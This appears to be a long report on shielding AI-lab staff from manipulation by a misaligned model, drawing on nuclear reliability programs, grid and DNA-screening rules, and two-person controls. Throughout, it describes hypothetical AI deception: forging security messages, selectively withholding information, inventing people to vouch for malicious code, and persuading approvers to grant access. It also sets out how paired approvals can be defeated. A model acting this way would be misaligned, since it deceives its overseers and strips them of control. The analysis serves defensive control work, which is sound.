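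Shrinking this group by removing access is difficult. The law gives powers to an office, so a security department can't take a power away from a minister who seldom uses it. It also can't reject a candidate whom voters have chosen. But senior officials often let deputies sign on their behalf, and a ministry can withdraw those permissions when it no longer needs them.

Aides who control what an official reads have no authority to give orders, so a list of people based on formal powers would leave them out. Kumarage and colleagues describe a tactic they call information control, in which a model shapes people's beliefs by selecting, withholding and emphasizing information, without making anything up. An aide who asks an AI system to summarize 200 pages in two could pass on the system's slant without noticing. How much this matters depends on what else the official hears. An aide who prepares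 everything a minister reads about a decision needs nearly as much protection as the minister. Each aide matters less if three offices brief the minister separately and don't all use the same AI system.

### Grid operators and CIP-004

The North American electricity industry already has detailed rules for identifying people with critical access. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The personnel standard now in force is *CIP-004-7*.

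Under CIP-004, a utility starts from its computer systems, which it has already classified by how badly their misuse could affect the grid. The rules apply to people who can log in to the more important systems or walk up to them unescorted. This includes a cleaner with a key to the control center but may exclude a chief executive without one. Utilities with only low-impact systems are exempt.

Before giving someone access, the utility has to confirm their identity, check their criminal record for the past seven years and train them. It must also verify that contractors and vendors have gone through equivalent checks. It may grant access only to people who need it, although it decides what counts as need. Every quarter, it checks that everyone with access has a record of authorization, and at least every 15 months it checks that each account's privileges are still necessary. The utility therefore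 has to remove unnecessary access regularly, rather than once like the invented AI company above.

When someone leaves, the utility has 24 hours to remove their ability to enter unescorted or connect remotely. If they move to another job, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, the approved successor to the current standard, gives the utility until the end of the day after it decides they no longer need the access.

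CIP-004 is a good model for choosing the group and keeping it small, but it offers much less protection against persuasion. A utility has to repeat the background check only every seven years, and an AI might win someone over in weeks. A criminal record also doesn't show whether a person trusts a chatbot too much, and there is no sign that such a check would have flagged Blake Lemoine. The nine required training topics include visitor control, recovery plans and the handling of sensitive information, but not manipulation.

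FERC approved the new version in March 2026. It takes effect on April 1, 2028, though utilities can adopt it earlier (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). It also covers people with access to hardware shared by several virtual computers. Someone who controls that hardware may be able to interfere with every virtual computer on it without an account on any of them.

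The new standard also shows why people who can waive a rule belong in the group. Utilities can already skip the training requirement in an emergency, and the new version lets them skip the background check too. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2023) explains that a utility can't demand such checks of first responders before letting them in. The exception is reasonable in those cases, but it gives an attacker a reason to deceive whoever decides there is an emergency.

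FERC was worried about a different exception, which NERC had proposed in several of its standards. It would let a utility skip certain requirements that its equipment could not meet. The utility would choose its own alternative safeguard and would not have to report doing so. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) accepted the wording but told NERC to set criteria for using the exception and to make utilities report it. An engineer who can declare that a system cannot support some protection can leave it exposed without touching the controls.

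### Reviewers of DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the protocol for handling matches that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced in 2009. A human expert reviews the order and accepts it, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. The reviewer has critical access because the company can't count on getting the DNA back once it has shipped.

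There are few reviewers, partly because biosecurity experts are scarce and expensive. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that a shortage of these experts was holding screening back, and that expert staff accounted for a growing share of costs as DNA became cheaper. A small group is easier to protect, but overworked reviewers have less time to question a plausible story.

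A company could remove its reviewers altogether, leaving an AI with no one there to persuade, but this isn't worthwhile if the reviewers catch things the software misses. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics objected that it was less effective than the methods many companies already used, and the manufacturers dropped the idea within months.

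Reviewers have to judge the customer as well as the sequence. The consortium's 2024 protocol recommends checking that a customer seems knowledgeable and consistent. This may expose an amateur, but a modern language model can easily produce knowledgeable, consistent writing. US government guidance from 2023 also mentions warning signs that depend less on conversation, such as an unusual payment method or a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

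Tests suggest that a customer's apparent identity strongly affects whether DNA synthesis companies will fill an order. Epstein and colleagues report that in 2024 most of the companies in one test were willing to fill orders designed to get past screening. The consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent university laboratories and had screened them correctly. That defense is fair, but it also implies that a good affiliation can settle a reviewer's doubts, which is a problem if an AI can use someone else's. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests planned for 2024 and 2025 that would measure this effect more directly by varying the customer's attributes.

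Since then, the United States has made these checks compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers. Under rules announced on November 5, 2026, these researchers must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of Science's reporting. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt expects them to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. If reviewers come to rely on those officers to vouch for customers, the officers will need protection too. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers.

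### People the lists leave out

An organization that follows all these steps will probably still miss some people. Administrators are the most serious omission, because someone who can reset passwords or change permissions effectively has all the access they can hand out. A help-desk worker who can reset the chief engineer's password, for example, should count as having the chief engineer's access. Kumarage and colleagues list persuading operators to grant wider permissions under false pretenses as one way a model might escape its limits.

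Contractors often have the same access as employees, but their own company hires and supervises them. CIP-004 deals with this by requiring utilities to verify contractors' background checks. A utility may still know little about which AI systems its contractors use or whether anyone at their company would notice a change in their behavior.

Maintainers of open-source software are even harder to protect, because the organizations that depend on them may not know their names. The maintainer whom an AI agent targeted in July 2026 didn't work for any of the people he would have exposed. A power company can't vet such volunteers, but it can require one of its own engineers to examine outside code before installing it. That engineer then has critical access, and the company can protect them.

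An executive's assistant may read the executive's mail, arrange meetings and send instructions in the executive's name. If staff act on those instructions without checking, the assistant has much of the executive's power and should be protected too.

An employee's family members usually have no access themselves, but an AI could threaten them, befriend them or learn from them what the employee is worried about. Background checks for all of them would be excessive, and they never agreed to the conditions of the job. The organization can instead tell them what an approach might look like and give them someone to call. If it didn't distinguish people who have access from people who merely know someone who does, the protected group would grow until it was too large to defend.

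Staff should lose their access when they leave, but this takes time. Under CIP-004-8, a utility has up to 30 days to change certain shared passwords that a departing employee knew, and longer if operating conditions require it. Employers also cannot revoke what former employees remember about the systems, or the trust of old colleagues who would still answer their messages.

### Whether a list helps the attacker

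A list of people with critical access would save an attacker a great deal of research. It would do the most harm to people outsiders would never think of, such as the contractor who looks after a large AI company's backups. Who runs the company is usually public knowledge, but few people could name that contractor without the list.

An AI system that works inside an organization may be able to read the permissions on the organization's computers and learn who has critical access, even if nobody has written down a list of names. Without a list, an attacker could know who has access when the people responsible for protecting them do not.

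It is better to make the list and guard it. It needs names and posts, but not debts, illnesses or interview notes, which could help a blackmailer. Separate teams can hold separate parts. No AI system should be able to read it, including the assistant that the personnel department uses to search its files. The electricity industry already protects comparable material. FERC's *Letter Order Approving Reliability Standards CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3* (2021) concerns rules for information that someone could use to get into grid systems without permission. Under CIP-004-8, a utility must authorize, review and revoke access to such information.

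Protective measures can reveal who is being protected even if the list stays secret. If only 32 employees carry a special phone, their colleagues will soon know who they are, and so may an AI that reads the office chat. The company could give the phone to all 207 people in the earlier example and reserve expensive measures, such as regular interviews, for the 32.

In biosecurity, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) similarly propose in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which DNA suppliers might let an order through. They combine this with a target that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. The secrecy would help little without the screening. Likewise, an AI that doesn't know which of ten employees is unprotected can try all ten with almost no effort or risk, unless one of the other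 nine reports it.

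## Nuclear personnel reliability programs

Once an organization knows who has critical access, it must decide whether it can trust those people, and keep checking that decision. The US government has done this for decades with the people who handle its nuclear weapons, using personnel reliability programs that certify people for sensitive posts, keep observing them and remove them when doubts arise. The Defense Department runs the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for the armed forces. The Energy Department runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP) for the people who build, maintain and transport the weapons and their materials. An AI laboratory with 32 people to protect could reasonably start from one of these programs.

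### Certification in the armed forces

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, divides nuclear posts into two categories. Critical posts mostly combine access to the weapons with the technical knowledge to misuse them. They include missile crews, bomber pilots, commanders of nuclear units and people who handle launch codes. Controlled posts, such as guards and crane operators, give access without the technical knowledge. People on the same base who hold neither kind of post, such as cooks, need no certification. Commanders have to keep the number of posts to a minimum and review the list every year.

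A candidate needs a security clearance, normally based on an investigation completed within the past five years. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and arrange a mental health consultation if something worries them. The candidate also takes a drug test. An officer called the certifying official then reads the personnel file, interviews the candidate in person and makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment".

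After certification, the official must keep monitoring members of the program. Members agree to let the official see their medical, police and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or each other that could affect reliability. If the official hasn't been able to observe a member for a while, as often happens with reservists, the official has to make up for it, perhaps with an extra interview, another drug test or a call to the member's civilian employer.

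An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them from nuclear duty without starting permanent removal. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. Permanent removal, or decertification, needs a more senior officer's approval and stays on the person's record. It is compulsory in some cases, for instance if the person has sold drugs, lost their clearance, or lost the certifying official's confidence. The last of these grounds gives commanders a lot of discretion. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, the Army and Navy let people rebut the decision in writing, while the Air Force only lets them ask a higher authority to reconsider.

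### The Energy Department's program

The HRP's rules, Part 712 of the federal energy regulations (eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*), cover anyone with access to the amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that need the strictest protection. They also cover anyone who works on, guards or transports nuclear explosives, and people who know the weak points in the security of nuclear shipments. A site can nominate other posts whose holders could do unacceptable damage, but it must first look for tighter controls that would make the nomination unnecessary, and adopt them if it can. The same principle applies when an organization removes unneeded access before adding protection.

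Every member goes through a four-part review at least once a year. A supervisor assesses their conduct, a doctor examines them, a manager weighs the results along with random drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist reviews their file. A psychologist interviews them when they join and every year afterward, and gives them a standardized psychological test at the start and every third year. The PRP manual does not require every candidate to take such a test, although the physician Herbert Abrams recommended one in the 1980s.

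Certain events trigger some of the HRP's checks, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A member who takes five days of sick leave in a row must see a program doctor or psychologist in person before returning to normal duties. A member who starts taking medication must report it immediately.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off sensitive work, bar them, even under escort, from areas where nuclear material is kept, and tell the program's management within 24 hours. The rules describe the removal as a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and it is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay. An employee whose certification is permanently revoked can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, but must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must resolve any doubt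 against the employee.

The program could still be given an expiry date. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, Part 712 would have lapsed after five years unless the department extended it. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department has withdrawn the rule and will use the ordinary public comment process instead.

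### Removals during the Cold War

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the Defense Department's PRP figures for 1975 to 1990. The program removed 5,128 of its 119,625 members in 1975, or 4.3 percent, and the rate peaked at 5 percent in 1978. In 1990 it removed 1,900 of its 66,510 members, or 2.9 percent. The program had shrunk mainly because the military had fewer weapons and storage sites and more automated security. The yearly figures add up to 66,133 removals, for the following reasons.

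| Reason for removal | People removed, 1975–1990 |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits that make a person unreliable | 13,413 |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (figures for 1978–1989) | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

These numbers are large, but they don't show how much harm the program prevented. Almost all of the people it removed would probably never have done anything terrible with a nuclear weapon. If 1 in 10,000 of them would have caused a disaster, the program would have prevented six or seven disasters in 16 years. If the figure were 1 in 10 million, it would very likely have prevented none. The table would look the same in both cases. Nobody has ever launched a US nuclear weapon without authority, but that may be mostly because of the locks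 on the weapons and the rules that require several people to act together.

The figures are also a poor guide to how many unreliable people remain. The 1990 total doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that there were at least 1,900 unstable people in the nuclear forces at any one time, because the military found those 1,900 over a whole year. If each had been unreliable for three months before anyone noticed, only about 475 of them would have been on duty on an average day. But the total also leaves out unreliable people whom nobody noticed, and the number of removals doesn't show how many of them there were.

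Trends are also hard to interpret. Abrams considered whether the removal rate had fallen because monitoring had become lax or because screening had improved, and concluded that the main cause was probably the military's drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy, introduced in 1981. *Human Reliability Implementation Guide* (Coates and Eisele, 2014), written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for organizations setting up such a program, treats a fall in positive drug tests as proof that testing works. Testing may have reduced drug use, but employees could also have switched to drugs that the test misses. Trends would be even harder to interpret at an AI laboratory, because a protected group of 32 would lose only about one person a year at the 1990 rate, and even a decade of removals would be too few to reveal much.

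### Warnings that nobody passed on

Individual cases reveal more about how these programs fail. In January 1989, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, shot himself in a guard tower at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. He had been talking about killing himself and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. According to the official account of a case a year later, which a lawyer for the family disputed, Shyam Drizpaul, a certified technician on a missile submarine, shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk and then killed himself. The Navy found that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and claim to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

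Abrams describes two more cases linked to Bangor in the same period, both murders by men certified under the program. None of the four cases involved an attempt to misuse a nuclear weapon, and Abrams chose the base because it had had such a bad year. But the people around Jelly and Drizpaul had seen many warning signs, and the program depended on those people to report them.

Commanders sometimes had reasons not to act on what they knew. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) reports that 23 suspected drug users in one Army missile battalion stayed in the PRP for lack of hard evidence. The commander at another missile site for three months ignored a subordinate's request for drug detection because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements. The chapter also cites a 1963 study of the Navy, which found that the most dangerous situations involved people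 who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first assigned, so careful initial screening would not have caught them.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found similar failures outside the nuclear forces. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors, yet his written evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to move to another base, where his current supervisors would no longer be responsible for him. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, worked at five US nuclear power plants and called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels". Apparently none of the fellow union members who heard his remarks reported them, although the rules required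 it.

One study that Bunn and Sagan cite found that 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. This is a fairly good argument for observing employees, but the study looked only at known saboteurs. It didn't measure how many harmless employees also worry their coworkers, and in most offices a fair number do.

### Trusting the people one likes

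Bunn and Sagan also warn managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. Their main example is the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In 1984, after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, because excluding people by religion would have contradicted her claim to be secular. That October, she was killed by two of the guards, including Beant Singh, a long-serving bodyguard and her favorite.

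Gandhi had a respectable reason for refusing to exclude guards by religion, which is also a crude way to find an assassin. But long service and affection were not good evidence of safety either. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had also been a trusted employee for many years.

The halo effect can cause two problems when the manipulator is an AI. Colleagues may excuse odd behavior in an engineer they like, as in any workplace. They may also excuse odd behavior in the AI system, because it has been polite, patient and useful to them for months. Nuclear programs have no equivalent of this second problem, because their staff do not work every day with the foreign intelligence services that might try to manipulate them.

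Even a trustworthy employee can do harm under duress. In 2004, robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by holding hostage the families of the two managers needed to open the vault. As Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can stop people from protecting their families.

### The missile-crew cheating scandal of 2014

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly proficiency test. By the end of the month, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that 92 officers had either cheated or known about it and kept quiet. They made up nearly half of the base's launch officers, whose job requires certification under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The Air Force suspended the 92 from crew duty, and in March it removed nine commanders.

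The officers seem to have been able to pass without cheating. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted, and James said this had created a climate of fear. Investigators discovered the cheating only because they found test answers on an officer's phone while looking into illegal drugs.

Peer observation failed at Malmstrom because the behavior was so common that it no longer looked strange, and reporting it would have meant turning in half of one's colleagues. At Bangor, by contrast, people ignored the strange behavior of one man. An AI that gradually persuaded a whole research team to take safety checks less seriously would put its members in much the same position as those at Malmstrom, because each would look normal to the others.

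Bunn and Sagan describe a similar case from the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, where the security contractor's managers told guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor earned good scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Any laboratory that rewards managers for having no manipulated staff should expect them to report no cases even when some exist.

### Bruce Ivins and the biological laboratories

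In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense institute. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

Bunn and Sagan accept that Ivins was probably responsible, but doubt that he meant to kill anyone. On their account, his main aim was to revive national interest in the anthrax threat, though he also stood to gain money and standing from a vaccine he had helped develop. He might well have passed a loyalty test, because he could have told himself he was serving his country.

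A psychiatric review would have had a better chance of flagging Ivins. A panel of behavioral experts reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental disturbance, which should have kept him from getting a security clearance if officials had known of it. His case supports the kind of screening nuclear programs do, at least for people who are seriously ill.

The government adopted only part of the nuclear model for laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national reliability program for everyone who works with these pathogens, because it saw too little evidence that such programs stop insiders to justify the burden on research. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage laboratories to take more responsibility for their own staff. President Obama ordered a review of the rules in 2010.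 Under regulations issued in 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterward, but each laboratory designs its own procedure.

AI companies are in a similar position to those laboratories. They compete for a small number of specialists, many of whom could easily work elsewhere, and intrusive screening might drive away the careful people a company wants to keep. Private companies also have less legal freedom than the military. US disability law generally lets an employer require a medical examination of a current employee only when it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

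### Stable, loyal and mistaken

Nuclear programs look for instability, addiction, debt, dishonesty and disloyalty. These checks make sense for someone who might sell plutonium, but none of the six reasons in the table above covers a person who has been deceived. Under the HRP, reliability means the ability to follow security and safety rules, and an executive who is misled into approving a dangerous release may not break any of those rules.

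Applied to AI manipulation, the screening works best against blackmail and bribery. The PRP's certifying officials consider whether someone is hiding conduct that would make them vulnerable to pressure, and count it in the person's favor if they have dealt with the problem. An engineer who has already told the company about an affair has much less to fear from an AI that discovers it. Money troubles are also worth knowing about, because they can make someone vulnerable to pressure or bribery.

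Screening does little against deception. An engineer who believes a forged message from the security team may have no debts, no secrets and an excellent record. No established psychological test measures resistance to AI persuasion. A laboratory that selected people for good character would benefit from having honest employees, but it couldn't assume they were hard to fool.

The most awkward case is an engineer who comes to sincerely believe, after months of conversation with a model, that its restrictions are cruel or that a safety test is pointless. Colleagues might well notice the change, but people at AI laboratories often disagree about such things, and some of the dissenters are right. Under the HRP, any doubt about a person counts against them. If a laboratory applied that rule to opinions, it would teach its staff to hide doubts about company policy, and it could lose the people most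 likely to object to a reckless release.

It would be safer to act on what people do with their access than on their opinions. An engineer who argues in a meeting that a model deserves more freedom should keep their job and probably their access. If an engineer tries to bypass an approval because of a model's claim of urgency, they should lose access the same day.

### What an AI laboratory could borrow

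Fast suspension is probably the most useful practice to copy. It stops an employee from doing harm before anyone has to decide whether they are dishonest, deceived or sincerely persuaded. It should come with full pay and leave no mark on the employee's record. The laboratory would also need enough trained staff to cover the gap, or its managers will behave like the Army commander who couldn't get replacements.

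An attacker could use false complaints to get people suspended. The AI agent that invented a German engineer in July 2026 to vouch for its malicious code could as easily have invented one to accuse the maintainer. If a single anonymous complaint were enough to suspend a cautious security officer, getting the officer suspended might be easier for an AI than persuading them. A person should therefore check within hours where a complaint came from, and the suspended employee's powers should not pass automatically to the next person on the list.

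Self-reporting is also worth copying, but the nuclear version asks people to report problems they know they have, and someone under the influence of a skilled manipulator may sincerely report that all is well. The HRP's rule about sick leave suggests a way around this, because the absence itself sends employees to the doctor, whether or not they feel unwell. A laboratory could similarly require staff to file a report whenever an AI system asks for wider access, urges secrecy or suggests skipping an approval, even if the request seems reasonable. These reports must never count against the people who make them, because after Malmstrom, laboratories should not expect staff to volunteer information that could end their careers.

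Observation has to be much more frequent than in the nuclear programs. Blake Lemoine went from his first conversations with LaMDA to a document for Google's executives in about half a year, so an annual review could have missed the whole process. The PRP's treatment of people who have been out of sight may be a better model. An engineer who spends three weeks working mostly alone with an AI system has, in a sense, been away from their colleagues, even if they were in the office every day. Before the engineer next uses their most sensitive access, a manager could talk with them for only half an hour about what the system proposed and what they now think of it. Nobody has tested whether this would reveal manipulation.

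Laboratories would also have to protect the program's records. Under the HRP, the psychologist keeps psychological records apart from other medical files, and only two senior medical officials may see them. An AI laboratory should also keep such records away from its models, as it should the list of protected people.

The supervisors are harder to secure. A manager at an AI company may well ask the company's own model to summarize an employee's work, draft the annual review or assess whether a complaint looks serious, and a model that had already won over the employee could use its answers to reassure the manager. In a nuclear program, by contrast, a commander judging whether a missile officer drinks too much does not usually take advice from the source of the problem. The people who certify others should do so without the model, and they belong in the protected group themselves.

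## Two-person rules when both people can be persuaded

Certification can't guarantee that any particular person will see through a lie, so nuclear forces also have a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action. To get around it, an AI would have to persuade both people, or persuade one who then persuades the other. How much protection the rule gives depends largely on whether the same approach would work on both.

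### How the rule works with nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to tell when someone is doing the task incorrectly. Even a loyal guard can't serve as a technician's second person without knowing anything about warheads, because the guard might not be able to tell sabotage from maintenance.

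The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each member of a two-person team to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, trained in nuclear safety, and assigned to the particular task. Areas where nobody may work alone are called "no-lone zones". If one member starts to do something wrong, the other must immediately step in and report it. Both remain responsible until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

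Under the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), a violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they don't touch it. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is acceptable if the colleague couldn't have done any damage in that time. An inspector can check whether someone had the opportunity to tamper without knowing what they intended, which would help if an AI had deceived someone who meant no harm.

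The Air Force also restricts who can pair up. Two people who have only interim certification can't form a team. Someone who controls the entrance to a no-lone zone can't count as the second person for a colleague inside it. People cleared for Sigma 14 information, an Energy Department category that covers ways to set off a weapon without authorization, can't join a team with access to a weapon. An unqualified specialist working in the zone needs an escort of two qualified people.

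### Signatures, split codes and quorums

Many organizations require a second signature, which is a weaker safeguard because the second person approves a description of the action and may never see the action itself. A manager who signs a form for moving test results off a server can't tell from the form whether the engineer also moved the model's weights.

Another approach is split knowledge, in which each person knows only part of a secret. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how the military set the codes of early electronic and mechanical locks on nuclear weapons. One person entered half of each code, and a second person entered the other half. The U.S. Air Force uses the same idea during some maintenance at missile launch centers, where two combination locks secure an entrance and nobody may know both combinations.

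Splitting a secret stops one person from opening the lock alone, but it doesn't control what happens once the lock is open. It also fails if one person gets both parts. In 1855, a railway company was sending gold from London to Paris in safes that each had two locks. According to Pedersen, the thief Edward Ager got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice inside the company and made an impression of the other himself after finding it in an unlocked cupboard. One person with both keys could open a safe alone. A computer that requires two employees' passwords has the same weakness if an AI can obtain both.

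An organization can also require more than two people. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, mentions that the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-man rule. A quorum rule accepts approval from any sufficiently large part of a group, such as any three of five people. Quorums let work continue when someone is ill, but they also let an attacker choose whom to approach.

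### Two-party control at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to use similar rules. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required authorization from two parties. This was one of more than 100 security controls it introduced for models needing ASL-3, its third level of protection. It also strengthened change management, the procedures for reviewing and approving changes to its systems. The two measures depend on each other, since someone who can't get permission to copy the weights might instead change the software that checks permissions.

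An earlier Anthropic post, *Frontier Model Security*, called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI and compared it to a vault that opens only for two people with two keys. Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups who might break into its network and work their way toward the weights. The comparison fits these attackers because a second approver gives them another account to break into. But a misaligned model that the company uses internally might already be talking to both approvers every day, and might have drafted the request they are reading.

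Approving access is also different from watching what someone does with it. An engineer who reviews a colleague's code change can read every line before it takes effect, much as a nuclear technician watches a colleague work. But if a colleague approves an engineer's login to the weight server for an hour, the engineer could do many things in that hour. It would be safer for the colleague to approve an exact command, and for the server to run only that command.

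Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems. This could slow the copying of a very large file even after two people had mistakenly approved it, as long as those two people couldn't lift the limit.

### How much a second person adds

Suppose that an AI has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of persuading any given employee to approve something harmful. If two people must both approve, and the AI's success with one is independent of its success with the other, the second person reduces the risk from 5 percent to 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05).

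Two colleagues are rarely independent. They may have had the same training, answer to the same manager and rely on the same AI system for advice. If both believe a forged message that appears to come from the security team, the two-person rule fails. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

Robbers have defeated two-person control by coercing both people in the same way. In 1983, six armed men entered a warehouse of the security company Brink's-Mat near Heathrow Airport. Pedersen reports that two guards held the keys and each knew only part of the vault's combination, so the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both of them. Both guards gave in, and the robbers left with three tons of gold. An employee working with the robbers had told them which guards to threaten.

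Let *p* be the chance of persuading one person, and let *b* be the share of that chance that comes from causes affecting everyone involved. The chance that both people fail is then roughly

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause persuades both people at once. The second is the chance that each gives in for separate reasons. Reliability engineers use the same approximation, known as the beta-factor model, for backup equipment. For three people, the second term is cubed instead of squared. The results below assume *p* is 5 percent.

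| Common-cause share (*b*) | Chance that two people both fail | Chance that three people all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

If half of the risk is shared, a pair is about ten times as likely to fail as it would be if their risks were independent, and adding a third person makes almost no difference. Training that made everyone half as easy to persuade would halve the pair's risk to about 1.3 percent. Reducing the shared portion from half to a tenth would do more, lowering the pair's risk to 0.7 percent even if no one became harder to persuade.

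The risk would be much higher if the company let any two people from a list of 20 approve the action. Even if all 20 were independent, the chance that at least two of them were persuadable would be 26 percent. The company would have to require five approvals from the 20 to get back to roughly the risk of one independent pair.

The 26 percent figure holds only if the AI can approach everyone without getting caught. But several people would usually refuse it first, and any of them might report it. If each refusal had a 20 percent chance of leading to a report, the AI would have only about an 11 percent chance of getting through ten refusals unreported. Reports help only if somebody investigates the first one before the AI finds its second approver.

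### Choosing the pair

The company should therefore choose who reviews each request, without input from the person or AI making it. If the company divided the 20 people into ten fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair had two persuadable people would be about 2.5 percent, compared with 26 percent if any two people can approve a request. Drawing one pair at random for each request would reduce the chance to 0.25 percent per request.

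If the pair is fixed, an AI would know which two people to manipulate and could spend months doing so. Two people who always work together may also stop checking each other carefully. Pedersen cites International Atomic Energy Agency advice to rotate members of two-person teams to reduce complacency. Drawing the pair at random after the requester has submitted the final wording gives some of the benefits of both fixed and rotating pairs, since the pool stays small but nobody knows in advance who will decide.

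Random assignment would give little protection if the AI could keep asking. If every request gave it a new 0.25 percent chance of success, 100 requests would give it about a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A refusal should therefore count against later requests for the same thing, even if they are worded differently, and the next such request should go to the security team with the reasons for the refusal.

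The two people also need separate sources of information. If an engineer says that a server is about to fail, the second approver should check the server's own records, because the engineer's summary would repeat any mistake the engineer had made. This problem is growing for nuclear forces as newer weapon systems depend more on digital technology. Two officers who read the same false information on their screens could both follow their procedures and still do the wrong thing. In December 2024, the Department of Defense reissued its standards for the safety and control of nuclear weapons to take account of digital threats.

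For the most dangerous actions, such as moving a model's weights to another company's machines, the second approver could work for a different employer. An outside auditor has less reason to worry about a delayed launch and doesn't depend on the engineer's manager for a promotion. But an outsider may understand the company's systems less well, and the nuclear rule requires both people to be able to recognize a wrong act. A lawyer who approves whatever the engineers say is technically necessary would not provide an independent check. The company would have to pay for someone who is both independent and expert, and give them time to learn how its servers work.

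Finally, the two people shouldn't get advice on the decision from the same AI system. If both ask the company's assistant whether a request looks safe, the same misleading answer has a good chance of persuading both. In the calculation above, sharing an adviser raises *b* toward 1.

### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which also apply to approvers, though to different degrees.

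Sagan's first reason was common-cause failure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains it with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine can keep a plane in the air if the first one stops, but every extra engine adds another chance of a fire that destroys the whole plane. Similarly, every new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan later cited a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

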